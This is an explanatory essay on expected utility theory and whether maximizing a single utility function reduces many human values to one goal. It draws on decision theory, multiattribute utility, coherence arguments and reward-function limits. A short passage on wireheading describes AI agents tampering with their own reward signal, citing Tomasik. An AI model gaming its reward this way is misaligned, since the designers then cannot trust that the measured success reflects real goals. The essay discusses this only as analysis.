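# Expected Utility Maximization and Complex Human Values: Does One Utility Function Lead to a Single Goal?

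## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational person chooses when the results of her choices are uncertain. Economists use it to explain why people buy insurance, philosophers use it to judge whether someone acted rationally, and many consequentialists use it to work out what a person ought to do when the consequences are uncertain. To apply the theory, a person gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. She then chooses the option with the highest sum.

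People's values do not look much like a single number. Suppose someone cares about her friends, music, understanding the world and how strangers fare, each for its own sake. If a decision theorist tells her to maximize a single quantity, she may wonder whether she can still value all four this way. The quantity might be one of the four, which would make the other three at best means to it. Or it might be a fifth thing called utility, which would make all four only means to that. Either way, she seems to have to choose between being consistent and keeping her values. Whether she really has to choose depends on what utility is and what exactly she fears losing.

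### Calculating expected utility

The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, considers whether to spend a year living on a boat and sailing the Caribbean. The boat may or may not be seaworthy, and she puts the chances at fifty-fifty. She gives a year on a sound boat a utility of 200, a year on a boat with storm damage 20, and a year at home 100 whatever the state of the boat. The expected utility of an action A is

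EU(A) = p(S₁) · u(O₁) + p(S₂) · u(O₂) + …

where S₁, S₂ and so on are the possible states of the world, p(S) is the probability of a state, and u(O) is the utility of the outcome that A brings about in that state. Living on the boat comes to 0.5 · 200 + 0.5 · 20 = 110. Staying at home comes to 100. She should go.

The 200 represents where the whole outcome stands in Thoma's ranking once she has taken into account everything that matters to her. Her list includes whether she can make a living, whether she will miss her friends and how bad the winter will be at home, but the number is not a measure of any of these. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book set the standard form for such problems, took the description of an outcome to cover everything that might happen to the person. So a person's many values enter the calculation when she describes and ranks the outcomes, before she assigns any numbers.

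The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to explain how to assign utilities. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, and we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1 = 3/4. We could equally set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, and Bangkok would then get 4. This method doesn't require knowing why she likes Cardiff.

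### The four axioms

The holiday method assumes that the traveller judges lotteries by their expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that this assumption holds if a person's preferences among lotteries meet four conditions, or axioms.

Completeness means that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires this, especially when the options are very different.

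Preferences are transitive if an agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Someone with intransitive preferences might be willing to swap A for B and B for C, yet strictly prefer A to C. After making both swaps, she will pay a little to exchange C for A. She then has what she started with, minus the payment, and a trader can repeat the cycle.

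Continuity requires that if A is worse than B and C is better than B, there is some probability at which an agent would be indifferent between B for certain and a gamble on A or C. People tend to resist this when A is death and C is an extra ten dollars. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, despite the small chance of being killed by a car.

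Independence is the condition that a possibility shared by two options should not affect which one an agent prefers. If she finds B at least as good as A, she should find a lottery between B and some third thing at least as good as a lottery between A and that same third thing, at the same odds. People often violate this condition, though it sounds reasonable. Maurice Allais devised the best-known example in the early 1950s, and one version uses a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400. In the second choice, both options pay nothing on tickets 35 to 100, and the other prizes stay the same. Many of the same people now choose the option with the $2,500 prize. No utility function can represent both choices as maximizing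 expected utility, because the two choices differ only in a prize that both options share.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as she does. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with the two sets of holiday numbers. They took the probabilities as given, whereas Savage later derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences, using a longer list of axioms.

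The four conditions concern the pattern of a person's preferences, whatever the options contain. Someone who values a dozen different things might satisfy all four, and having simple wants doesn't guarantee that a person will. In Allais's example, every prize is money, yet people who care about nothing else in the choice can still violate Independence.

### Two meanings of utility

Much of the trouble with this question comes from the word "utility". Blaise Pascal, analysing gambles in the seventeenth century, treated money as the quantity to maximize. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility in 1738, partly because a given sum seems to matter less to people who already have a lot. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill later took utility to be pleasure and the absence of pain. On that view, utility is something a person can have more or less of and can try to get. If she ought to maximize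 it, her friends and her music become ways of producing pleasure.

Thoma points out an awkward consequence of treating utility in expected utility theory as pleasure. If rationality requires a person to maximize her own expected pleasure, she can never rationally give up some of it to make someone else happier. Partly for this reason, modern writers who think of utility as something real in the mind usually take it to be the strength of a desire or preference. A person can strongly desire things that will never give her any pleasure.

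Many decision theorists go further and treat a utility function as a convenient record of preferences that a person already has. Savage presented his theory this way. On this view, saying that she maximizes utility means that her preferences are consistent enough for such a record to exist, not that she wants utility in addition to the other things she wants.

The mathematics fits the bookkeeping view better than the substance view. The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so it makes no sense to say that one outcome has twice the utility of another. We also can't compare amounts of utility between people without further assumptions. Two travellers might have identical utility functions over the three holidays even though one thinks the options range from living hell to a dream come true and the other from bad to quite bad, which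 could not happen if the numbers measured amounts of pleasure.

If utility only records preferences, it may be too easy to find a utility function for anyone. Thoma illustrates the worry with a person whose preferences run in a circle, from a to b to c and back to a. She can escape the charge of irrationality by insisting that "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" are different outcomes. If people can always redescribe outcomes this way, every pattern of choice satisfies the axioms, and we learn little from the fact that complex values satisfy them too. John Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if it would not be irrational to prefer one to the other. Some restriction of this kind seems necessary if the axioms are to exclude anything, but it requires a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, and the four axioms do not supply one.

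Even with this restriction, the theory offers little advice about what to care about. In *On expected utility, part 2*, Joe Carlsmith discusses a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving a thousand. He writes that maximizing expected utility requires such choices to be consistent with one another but gives no guidance about what is "worth it".

### Ends, means and complex values

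People want some things only for what they lead to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, gives a standard treatment in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). In his example, a man wants to give his sister penicillin and wants to save her life. English uses "want" for both, but he would no longer want to give her the penicillin if he learned that it would kill her. The penicillin has instrumental value, which depends entirely on its expected consequences. His sister's life has terminal value, which means he values it for its own sake.

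Yudkowsky then formalizes the decision. The utility is 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies. She survives with probability 0.9 if her brother gives her penicillin and 0.3 if he does not, so the expected utilities of the two actions are 0.9 and 0.3. The utility function assigns values only to outcomes, so it does not include penicillin. The drug is valuable only because giving it makes the sister more likely to survive. If the brother changes his beliefs about the drug, its instrumental value changes without any change to the utility function.

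Given this distinction, the worry is that a terminal value could vanish or become a means to another terminal value. A maximizer can drop a means that has stopped working without any loss to anyone's values.

Complex values, or complexity of value, is the claim that people have many terminal values and that no simple principle generates them all. Its defenders often cite the American philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures and people seem to value for their own sake. The list, which ends with "etc.", includes life and health, consciousness and activity, pleasure and contentment, knowledge, wisdom and the experience of beauty. It also includes moral virtue, love, friendship, cooperation, a just distribution of goods, power and achievement, freedom and self-expression, a harmonious life and the esteem of others. Security and adventure are both on the list, though they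 conflict in most lives.

A list like this shows what people seem to value, but some of the entries may be means rather than ends. A hedonist would say that almost all of them are means to pleasure. Yudkowsky thinks it is hard to tell, because people do not store the history of how they came to value things. He describes the attempt to sort ends from means as error-prone archaeology.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

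The fear that a maximizer must give up all but one of its values can mean several things, and an argument for one does not necessarily support the others.

Having a single goal can mean being able to value only one thing, which is a claim about what the utility function can contain. The four axioms don't support this claim, because they place no limit on what a person may consider when ranking her options. People who believe it are probably thinking of utility as a substance she wants more of, when it is a number that represents her ranking.

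It can also mean that a maximizer will pursue only one thing, however many it values. This is a claim about behaviour, so it can be true of people who have several distinct values. A donor who cares about both malaria and literacy may still give her whole hundred pounds to the malaria charity because she thinks each pound does more good there. Whether maximizers generally act as she does depends on prices, the size of the budget and how quickly the benefit of spending more on each thing declines.

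It can also mean that a maximizer will pursue only its own reward signal, which is the pleasure or internal meter reading that normally marks success. Getting this signal by tampering with it is called wireheading. Tomasik (2014) distinguishes simple learners, which optimize the raw input they receive, from agents whose goals concern the outside world as they believe it to be. An agent of the second kind may refuse to wirehead because faking the signal would leave its goals less satisfied, judged by its present values. He calls the argument speculative and says that experience with real AI systems may prove it wrong.

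The same issue comes up in a much older argument about selfishness, which Yudkowsky addresses in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. A philosopher claims that a mother who helps her son really wants only the happiness of believing that he is well. Yudkowsky asks about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck. The philosopher replies that she must have attached more importance to that decision than to the alternatives. But here the philosopher has switched from the utility of outcomes to the expected utility of actions. The mother does use her own mind to choose, as every chooser must, but she is choosing a future in which her son is alive. She would not accept a future in which she falsely believes that he is alive as a substitute.

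The word "collapse", meaning the reduction of many values to one, could describe any of these three results, so each use needs to specify which. One result can occur without another. For example, a collector who values only stamps has a single value but no reason to wirehead, because a pleasant delusion of a full album would not give her any stamps.

### Using the theory to run a life

In *How does real world expected utility maximization work?*, XiXiDu, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong, asked how to apply expected utility maximization in practice, using the example of a trip Yudkowsky had made to New York. To show that the trip maximized his expected utility, Yudkowsky would have had to write down everything he wanted as a precise utility function, list every action open to him, trace each to its possible consequences, and assign a probability to every one, including a plane crash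 and, in principle, abduction by aliens. Before any of that, he would have had to work out whether the calculation was worth making, and whether it was worth working that out. XiXiDu also asked how anyone could assign utilities without making up numbers, and where to stop.

*Real-life expected utility maximization [response to XiXiDu]* says the best short answer to how people should maximize expected utility in real life is "don't". People decide by intuition, and even when they deliberate, they use intuition to judge their first intuitions. The theory provides a standard for judging decisions. Psychologists could not have called any habit of thought a bias without some idea of what unbiased judgement would look like. A person who notices a specific way her choices depart from the standard should correct it, but if she notices none, she needn't worry that she can't formalize everything in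 her head.

Thoma makes much the same distinction between expected utility theory as a normative theory, which is a standard for whether an action was rational, and as an action-guiding theory, which is a method for deciding. An action can meet the standard even if the agent calculated nothing. The theory could therefore be a good normative theory but a bad guide to action, if most people are poor at estimating expected utilities and do better with simple rules of thumb.

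A comment under the reply asked what expected utility contributes if people use it to choose a large goal, such as reducing the risk of human extinction, but ignore it when they book flights. One answer was that rough magnitudes are enough when the options differ enormously in their stakes. Another participant recalled a decision analysis course for engineers that accepted "Should I go to New York this week, or not?" as a proper question, but not "What should I do this week?" These habits are sensible, but they don't amount to a rule for where to stop using expected utility. It is doubtful that there is one, since any such rule would itself need weighing against the alternatives.

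A commenter in XiXiDu's original thread also raised a version of the worry about losing one's values. The commenter argued that utility must rest on something measurable, such as happiness or money, if it is to be more than a made-up number, but that a maximizer will then pursue whatever converts most easily into everything else, such as computing power, and have to ignore its complex values. Part of this is just the pursuit of means to other goals. As another commenter observed, chess players try to stay ahead in pieces because it usually helps them win, and money is similarly useful whatever its owner eventually wants to do with it. The argument is stronger about the measure itself. A person who decides to count only happiness, or only money, has a utility function that values her friends and her music only as sources of the thing she counts. This loss comes from her choice of measure,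 which she made before she maximized anything.

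## How one utility function can hold many values

A person who counts only happiness, or only money, could have chosen a utility function that includes more values. In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), Yudkowsky writes that a utility function "can contain an arbitrary number of terms". A mother's love for her daughter, for example, can have its own term if it does not derive from any other value. The essay is about people who think they have found the one principle from which all other values follow. Yudkowsky kept meeting people who believed that some very simple utility function would make a superintelligent AI safe, and he partly blamed his own vocabulary. He had used "supergoal" for whatever an agent steers towards, and some readers took it to mean a goal that overrides all others.

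Yudkowsky also suggests a way to tell whether someone really holds a single principle. Suppose a man proposes that an AI should maximize complexity. When asked about mothers and children, he replies that the AI would encourage family relationships because they are complex. Yudkowsky answers that an agent really maximizing complexity would look for something more complex than a family. He adds that by defending complexity on the grounds that it leads to parental love, the man has revealed that he values the love. If the man valued only complexity, he would have to say that parental love is good only so far as it makes the world more complex.

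This shows that some people misdescribe their own values, but it doesn't show that nobody could have a simple utility function. In an addendum, Yudkowsky says that the essay is only about why simple utility functions fail to compress human values. One commenter thought that people should try the compression anyway. In the commenter's experience, when a short list of principles conflicts with a personal morality, the morality often needs to change.

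### Adding values together

A person with several terms still has to combine them. Engineers and policy analysts do this with multiattribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1993). An attribute is a measure of how well an outcome meets some objective, and the basic question is how much of one objective a person would give up for a fixed gain in another. The simplest answer is the additive form:

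u(x₁, …, xₙ) = k₁u₁(x₁) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the level of attribute i, uᵢ scores that attribute alone from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the k's are positive weights that sum to 1.

The textbook *Making Good Choices* applies a version of this to a couple choosing between honeymoons in Europe, Hawaii and the Caribbean. They weight seven criteria: price at 0.38, beach temperature at 0.19, beach quality at 0.11, and art museums, nature reserves, casino shows and dancing at 0.08 each. The couple score every outcome from −10 to 10 on each criterion, multiply by the weights and add. If all goes well, the Caribbean scores 7.58, Europe 4.31 and Hawaii 3.22. But there is a 33% chance of violent storms in the Caribbean, a 25% chance of a hotel strike in Europe and a 20% chance of catching flu in Hawaii. With these risks included, the expected utilities are 2.06 for Europe, 1.77 for the Caribbean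 and 0.57 for Hawaii, so the couple should go to Europe.

The example is flawed because, in an additive function, the score for price may depend only on the price. The couple score the Caribbean price at 10 in good weather and −10 if a storm ruins the trip, although they pay $2,500 either way. Presumably they think a low price is no comfort when the holiday is a disaster. That seems reasonable, but an additive function can't represent it. If each destination's price score stays the same whatever happens, the expected utilities become 4.29 for the Caribbean, 3.11 for Europe and 1.41 for Hawaii, and the couple should go to the Caribbean instead.

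Decision analysts call the missing condition additive independence. Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, a set of engineering slides based on Keeney and Raiffa's book, gives a test for it. Take two levels of one attribute, y and y′, and two levels of another, z and z′. A person must be indifferent between these two lotteries:

- a 50–50 chance of (y, z) or (y′, z′)
- a 50–50 chance of (y, z′) or (y′, z)

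Each level has the same probability in both lotteries, which differ only in which levels occur together. If she cares about which levels occur together, no additive utility function represents her preferences.

### When one value affects the worth of another

Suppose someone cares about friendship and achievement, and we score each from 0 to 1 as f and a. She compares a one-sided life, with f = 1 and a = 0.25, to a balanced life in which both are 0.6. The table gives the utility of each life under four functions. Each function assigns 0 to a life with neither good and 1 to a life with both in full.

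| Utility function | One-sided life (1, 0.25) | Balanced life (0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5f + 0.5a | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| 0.3f + 0.3a + 0.4fa | 0.475 | 0.504 |
| 0.7f + 0.7a − 0.4fa | 0.775 | 0.696 |
| 0.5√f + 0.5√a | 0.750 | 0.775 |

Under the additive function 0.5f + 0.5a, the one-sided life has the higher utility. Adding the product term 0.4fa, with smaller separate weights, reverses the ranking. Raising achievement from 0 to 1 then adds 0.3 to the utility of a friendless life and 0.7 to that of a life full of friendship, perhaps because she wants people to share her successes with. This makes the two goods complements. If the product term is negative, they are substitutes, and having plenty of one makes the other matter less. She can also favour balance without any interaction between the goods if each has diminishing returns, as in the square-root function. Each row of the table is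 a single utility function that values both goods, and whether its maximizer prefers the balanced life depends on the function's form.

The product term also affects how she should gamble. Suppose she can choose between two coin tosses. The first gives her either both goods in full or neither, and the second gives her either full friendship alone or full achievement alone. Under the additive function, each toss has an expected utility of 0.5. Under 0.3f + 0.3a + 0.4fa, the first still has an expected utility of 0.5, but the second has only 0.3. Someone who wants balance because of the product term should therefore choose the first toss, even though it might leave her with nothing. If she finds that unacceptable, the product term does not describe her preferences, and diminishing returns may fit them better.

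Analysts call the functions with a product term multiplicative, because they can rewrite them as a product. For this example, with k = 0.4/(0.3 · 0.3) ≈ 4.44,

1 + k·u = (1 + 0.3k·f)(1 + 0.3k·a)

This form requires a weaker condition than additive independence. One attribute is utility independent of another if a person's preferences among gambles on the first do not depend on the level of the second. Keeney (1976), in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, states that if two attributes are utility independent of each other, the utility function must be additive or multiplicative. The same is true for three or more attributes if at least one is utility independent of all the others and the trade-off between it and any second attribute does not depend on the levels of the rest.

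Analysts can check these conditions by asking questions. In an example that Panchal takes from Keeney and Raiffa, a fire department wants to limit deaths, injuries, property damage and public anxiety, and uses the arrival times of three engines and two ladder trucks as stand-ins. An analyst fixes the second ladder's arrival at 6 minutes. He then asks what certain arrival time for the first ladder would be as good as a 50–50 chance of 1 minute or 5. He repeats the question with the second ladder at 8 minutes. If the answer does not change, the first ladder's time passes that check for utility independence. The finished function combines a ladder score and an engine score, each running from 0 for immediate arrival down to −1:

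u = 0.24u(ladders) + 0.16u(engines) − 0.6u(ladders)u(engines)

The interaction has a larger coefficient than either score has separately. The weight on the ladder score is 0.24 if the engines arrive immediately and 0.84 if they take as long as possible, which makes sense because the first truck to reach a fire matters most.

If the independence conditions fail, a person who satisfies the four axioms still has a utility function, but it is harder to find. A general form that allows interactions among every group of attributes has a constant for each group, or 1,023 constants for ten attributes. Keeney thinks the additive and multiplicative forms are the practical ones for four or more attributes, and that they are often good approximations when their conditions don't quite hold. Someone may write down a simple weighted sum of her values because it is convenient, so we can't infer from it that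 her values don't interact.

### Must the values form a weighted sum?

According to a well-known argument, a weighted sum is more than a convenience. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if every member of a group has a utility function, and so does the group as a whole, then the group's function must be a weighted sum of the members' functions, plus a constant. Theproof assumes that whenever two lotteries have equal expected utility for every member, they also have equal expected utility for the group. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) restates the theorem.

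We can apply the same mathematics to one person by replacing the members of the group with her values. She ranks lotteries by friendship alone, by achievement alone, and so on for each value, and each ranking satisfies the axioms. Her overall ranking satisfies them too. Finally, if two lotteries are equally good by every one of her values, she is indifferent between them overall. It follows that

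U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

up to a constant. The reason is that her overall expected utility can depend only on the list of expected utilities for the separate values. If we toss a coin to decide between two lotteries, every number on that list is the average of its values for the two lotteries, and so is the overall expected utility. A function that turns averages into averages in this way must be linear.

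This seems to rule out 0.3f + 0.3a + 0.4fa. Both coin tosses in the friendship example give an expected score of 0.5 for friendship and 0.5 for achievement, yet she prefers one to the other. This violates the condition that she be indifferent between options with the same expected score on each of her values. She could reply that she also cares about having the two goods together, which the condition left out. If we count this as a third value, with fa as its utility, her overall function is a weighted sum of three values and the theorem holds. So the theorem restricts her only once we have settled what counts as one of her values.

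It also does little to determine the weights. As stated, the condition covers only cases of indifference, so it allows a weight to be zero or negative. A stronger requirement, that she prefer any lottery that is better by one value and no worse by the others, excludes zero and negative weights as long as the values can vary separately. But it still allows any set of positive weights, including 0.98 on friendship and 0.01 on each of two other values. The weights also mean little until she fixes a unit for each value. If she multiplies all her friendship scores by ten and divides the friendship weight by ten, her choices stay the same. Some philosophers doubt that values as different as friendship and knowledge have a common scale.

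The argument is probably weaker for one person's values than for groups. Each member of a group has her own preferences, including an attitude to risk, but a value such as friendship does not. It therefore isn't obvious what, other than the person's overall preferences, would make one ranking of gambles on friendship correct. If we need those preferences to construct the separate rankings, the rankings aren't independent evidence about how she should combine them.

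### A utility function for any behaviour

So far we have asked what form a utility function takes under various conditions. With no conditions at all, there is a utility function for anything an agent might do. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives the construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). An agent's policy specifies what it does after every possible history of the world. For each history h and action a, let

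U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent scores 1 at every step and would score less if it departed from the policy, so it maximizes U. This works for a robot that constantly twitches, for an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and for one that follows a randomly generated list of instructions. Nobody could run a money pump on these agents, and they probably have no preferences to exploit.

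This makes compatibility very easy to establish. However many things a person values, and however she balances them, her behaviour maximizes some utility function. But so does the twitching robot's, so we learn almost nothing about someone from the fact that she maximizes a utility function. Thoma's example of circular preferences led to the same difficulty, because a person can excuse such preferences by describing the outcomes more finely. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is more informative when an agent faces real lotteries and we limit what can count as an outcome. Shah notes that we can learn more from it if outcomes are snapshots of the world at a moment rather than whole histories, but that snapshots leave out some things we care about. For instance, a climber may want to reach the summit on foot, but a snapshot of her standing there might look the same if a helicopter had dropped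 her off.

Shah was arguing against the view that any sufficiently intelligent AI must pursue goals in the dangerous way people fear. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts the construction but thinks he concludes too much from it. Coherence arguments, such as the money pump, are meant to show that agents who violate the axioms do worse by their own standards. She points out that this disadvantage could make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. The arguments also apply to an agent's actual preferences and beliefs, and those preferences can be inconsistent even if an observer can invent a utility function that fits the agent's behaviour.

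She imagines a software assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The assistant might have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But suppose it just wants its owner to have a gym membership, preferably a better one, and more money, and it weighs these wants differently in different comparisons. Then it is wasting money it wants to keep, which gives it a reason to change.

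In her reply, Grace considers a creature that is indifferent about whether to trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. She thinks it is more likely to settle on an exchange rate of twelve than to acquire an entirely new desire. Its trade-offs would then be consistent, and it would still value both colours. If this is typical, pressure towards coherence doesn't by itself reduce the number of things an agent values. However, Grace presents this as a guess about how preferences are likely to be reformed, and says that the right way to correct inconsistent preferences may not be well defined. She also doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that people still make the inconsistent choices in Allais's example.

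### What a summed reward cannot express

A utility function over whole histories can hold almost anything, but people who build AI systems often use something narrower. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each step it receives a number, R(s, a), that depends only on its current state s and its action a. Its total for a whole history is

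G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Skalse and Abate ask which combinations of several objectives a designer could replace with one reward of this kind. They count a replacement as successful only if it ranks every policy, good or bad, in the same order as the original combination.

They prove that if one reward can do this, a weighted sum of the separate rewards can too. So, except in special cases, a designer can't use a single reward to give one objective strict priority, rank policies by their worst score or by how many targets they meet, or maximize one objective while keeping another above a minimum.

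Some of these rules are incompatible with expected utility maximization itself, so we shouldn't attribute every exclusion to the reward format. Suppose one policy has expected scores of 1 for friendship and 0 for achievement, and another has 0 and 1. Someone who ranks policies by the lower of the two expected scores gives both a 0. But if she tosses a coin to choose between them, both expected scores are 0.5, so she prefers the coin toss to either policy, which violates Independence.

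Skalse and Abate's result about risk identifies a limit specific to summed rewards. Most people would take $900,000 for certain over a 50% chance of $2,000,000. Expected utility theory can represent this preference by making utility a curved function of money. But if the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, no second reward has a total that is a curved function of the first reward's total across every possible history. Designers can change only the total's zero point and unit. A cautious agent needs to know how much it has already accumulated to decide whether a gamble is worth taking, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action may not reflect that amount.

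The same problem arises for 0.3f + 0.3a + 0.4fa if f and a build up over a lifetime. The value of another success depends on how much friendship the person has had so far, so no fixed reward for each success is right. A designer could avoid this by including running totals in the state. Skalse and Abate keep the states as they are, and acknowledge that some environments already contain enough information. They object to relying on this because the designer would need to know the environment in detail and the reward might not work elsewhere.

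They also discuss what they call modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. One example is the instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting point. A designer who knows the environment can list the states from which return is possible and reward the agent accordingly, but no single ordinary reward gives the right ranking in every environment. Frankena's list of values includes freedom, which people want partly because it gives them options they may never use.

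How much these limits matter depends on what the reward has to do. If it only has to make one particular policy the best one, a suitable reward exists for any policy that picks a definite action in each state, much as in Shah's construction. Skalse and Abate also require the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly, because learning programs rarely find the best policy in a complex environment.

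A related dispute is whether maximizing a single reward is enough to produce general intelligence. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in "Reward is enough" (2021) that it is, and Vamplew and colleagues disagreed in 2022. According to Skalse and Abate, Vamplew's group used qualitative arguments and biological evidence to argue that agents with several rewards can capture important aspects of intelligence that agents with one cannot. The theorems don't settle this dispute, because an agent might become highly intelligent by maximizing a reward that leaves out much of what its designers value. Designers also don't have to use a single reward, since researchers have already written learning algorithms for strict priorities, minimum thresholds and risk aversion.

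## When maximizing puts everything into one value

A person with many values may still spend all her money on one of them, like the donor who gave her whole hundred pounds to the malaria charity. Whether she does depends mostly on how much good her next pound or hour would do for each value.

### The rule for dividing a budget

Suppose she divides a fixed budget between two values, putting a units into one and b into the other. If the last unit she put into the first value added less utility than another unit would add to the second, she could do better by moving it. At the best division, no such move helps. So if she spends on both values, the last small unit spent on each must add the same utility. If she spends nothing on the second, even its first unit must add no more than the last unit of the first. In symbols:

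∂U/∂a = ∂U/∂b if a and b are both above zero

∂U/∂a ≥ ∂U/∂b if b is zero

Each derivative is a marginal utility, the rate at which utility rises as she spends more on that value. Economists call the outcome in the second line a corner solution, an optimum that gives all of a resource to one use.

A utility maximizer compares how much utility a little more of each value would add, not how important each value is overall. Someone might think friendship far more important than music and still spend this evening at a concert because she has seen her friends every night this week.

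Equalizing marginal utilities gives the best division if returns diminish, meaning each further unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. If returns increase, it can give the worst division. With utility a² + b² and a budget of 10 units, the marginal utilities are equal at five units each, for a total utility of 50. Putting all ten units into either value gives 100, so the maximizer drops one value even though both have equal weight.

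How values interact also affects whether maximizing puts everything into one of them. Suppose she has one unit of effort to divide between friendship (f) and achievement (a). Under the earlier function, 0.3f + 0.3a + 0.4fa, she does best with half on each, because the product term is largest there. Under 0.7f + 0.7a − 0.4fa, where having one good makes the other matter less, she does best by putting all her effort into either one.

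### How quickly returns diminish

If her utility function is 3a + b, each unit of a adds 3 and each unit of b adds 1, however much she already has. With 100 units to divide, she would therefore put them all into a. She would do the same if the function were 1.01a + b. She would be indifferent between all divisions only if the weights were exactly equal.

If the weights stay at 3 and 1 but returns diminish, her utility could be 3 ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises ever more slowly as the amount grows. The marginal utilities are 3/a and 1/b, which are equal when a is three times b, so she spends 75 on a and 25 on b. She would split any other budget in the same proportions. Both values always get something, because the logarithm falls without limit as the amount approaches zero.

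Between these two cases is the family 3aʳ + bʳ, with r between 0 and 1. The closer r is to 1, the more slowly returns diminish. Doubling the spending on a value multiplies its contribution by about 1.41 if r is 0.5, by 1.87 if r is 0.9, and by 2 if r is 1. Setting the marginal utilities equal gives 3raʳ⁻¹ = rbʳ⁻¹, and therefore

a/b = 3^(1/(1−r))

| r | Units of a for each unit of b | Units of b in a budget of 100 |
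|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 81 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 59,049 | 0.0017 |
| 1 | all of the budget goes to a | 0 |

The collapse of her pursuits into one value is therefore a matter of degree. At r = 0.9 she still spends something on b, so this isn't strictly a corner solution, but nobody watching her would be able to tell it from one.

She would also lose little by dividing her units differently. If she gave b ten of her 100 units at r = 0.9, she would still get about 95% of the utility gain that the best division offers over spending nothing. A strict maximizer won't accept even that loss, but someone who maximizes only roughly could end up with either division.

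### Losing a share without losing a level

A small budget can also make a value look as though it has disappeared when it hasn't. Suppose a woman's utility is ln(1 + x) + 0.01y, where x is what she spends on her family's comfort and y is what she gives to strangers. The marginal utility of x is 1/(1 + x), which falls as she spends more, while the marginal utility of y is always 0.01. She therefore does best by spending the first 99 units on her family and giving the rest to strangers, so with a budget of 99 or less she gives strangers nothing.

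| Budget | Spent on x | Spent on y | Share going to y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 99 | 901 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 9,901 | 99% |

Judging by her spending, she seems to care mainly about her family when her budget is 99 and mainly about strangers when it is 10,000. Her utility function is the same in both cases. Her family has as much comfort with the larger budget as with the smaller one, but that comfort takes up only a tiny fraction of its former share of her spending.

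The shares of her budget that a person gives to different things are therefore poor evidence about what she values, unless we also know how large the budget is and how quickly returns diminish. If she fears that maximizing will crowd out her friendships, the relevant question is whether she will have less friendship than before, since a smaller fraction of a much larger budget may be no loss.

### Landsburg's argument for giving to one charity

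Charitable giving is the most familiar practical case of a corner solution. Landsburg (1997) argues in *Giving your all* that someone who gives small sums and cares only about the people she helps should give all her donations to a single charity. He imagines a donor who gives $100 to CARE, which fights hunger, and plans to give $100 to the American Cancer Society the next day. Her first gift implies that she judges $100 to do more good at CARE. That gift barely changes world hunger, so CARE should still be the better choice the next day.

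In a further thought experiment, he tells her that he is giving $100 to CARE himself. She presumably wouldn't respond by giving her own first $100 to the cancer charity instead of CARE. If his $100 to CARE does not change the best use of her money, it is hard to see why her own first $100 to CARE should.

The mathematics is short. Suppose three charities already have x, y and z, and she adds Δx, Δy and Δz, which sum to a fixed amount. If her gifts are small, the resulting utility is approximately

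U(x, y, z) + (∂U/∂x)Δx + (∂U/∂y)Δy + (∂U/∂z)Δz

This has the same form as 3a + b, so everything should go to the charity with the largest derivative. *The one charity theorem* gives essentially the same proof for any number of charities. It assumes that utility varies smoothly with the charities' performance, and that their performance varies smoothly with their funding. She would be indifferent between charities tied for the largest derivative, but exact ties are overwhelmingly unlikely.

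The proof allows returns to diminish for each charity as a whole. But a small donor affects only a tiny piece of the curve, which is almost straight if the curve is smooth. For instance, if a charity has $100 million and the good it does is proportional to the square root of its funds, the last dollar of a $100 gift does about one part in two million less good than the first. Splitting the gift could help only if another charity were within that margin of being equally good. According to *How many causes should you give to?*, most charities are large enough that a donor's ten-thousandth dollar does about as much good as the first.

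A donor can have several values and still have reason to give to only one cause. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, considers such a donor in *Should you only donate to one charity?* She gives to separate charities against disease, crime and poverty because she wants to end all three. The organization agrees that people have many values, but argues that one of them will be the most pressing at any given time, or the easiest to make progress on, and that she should put her money there.

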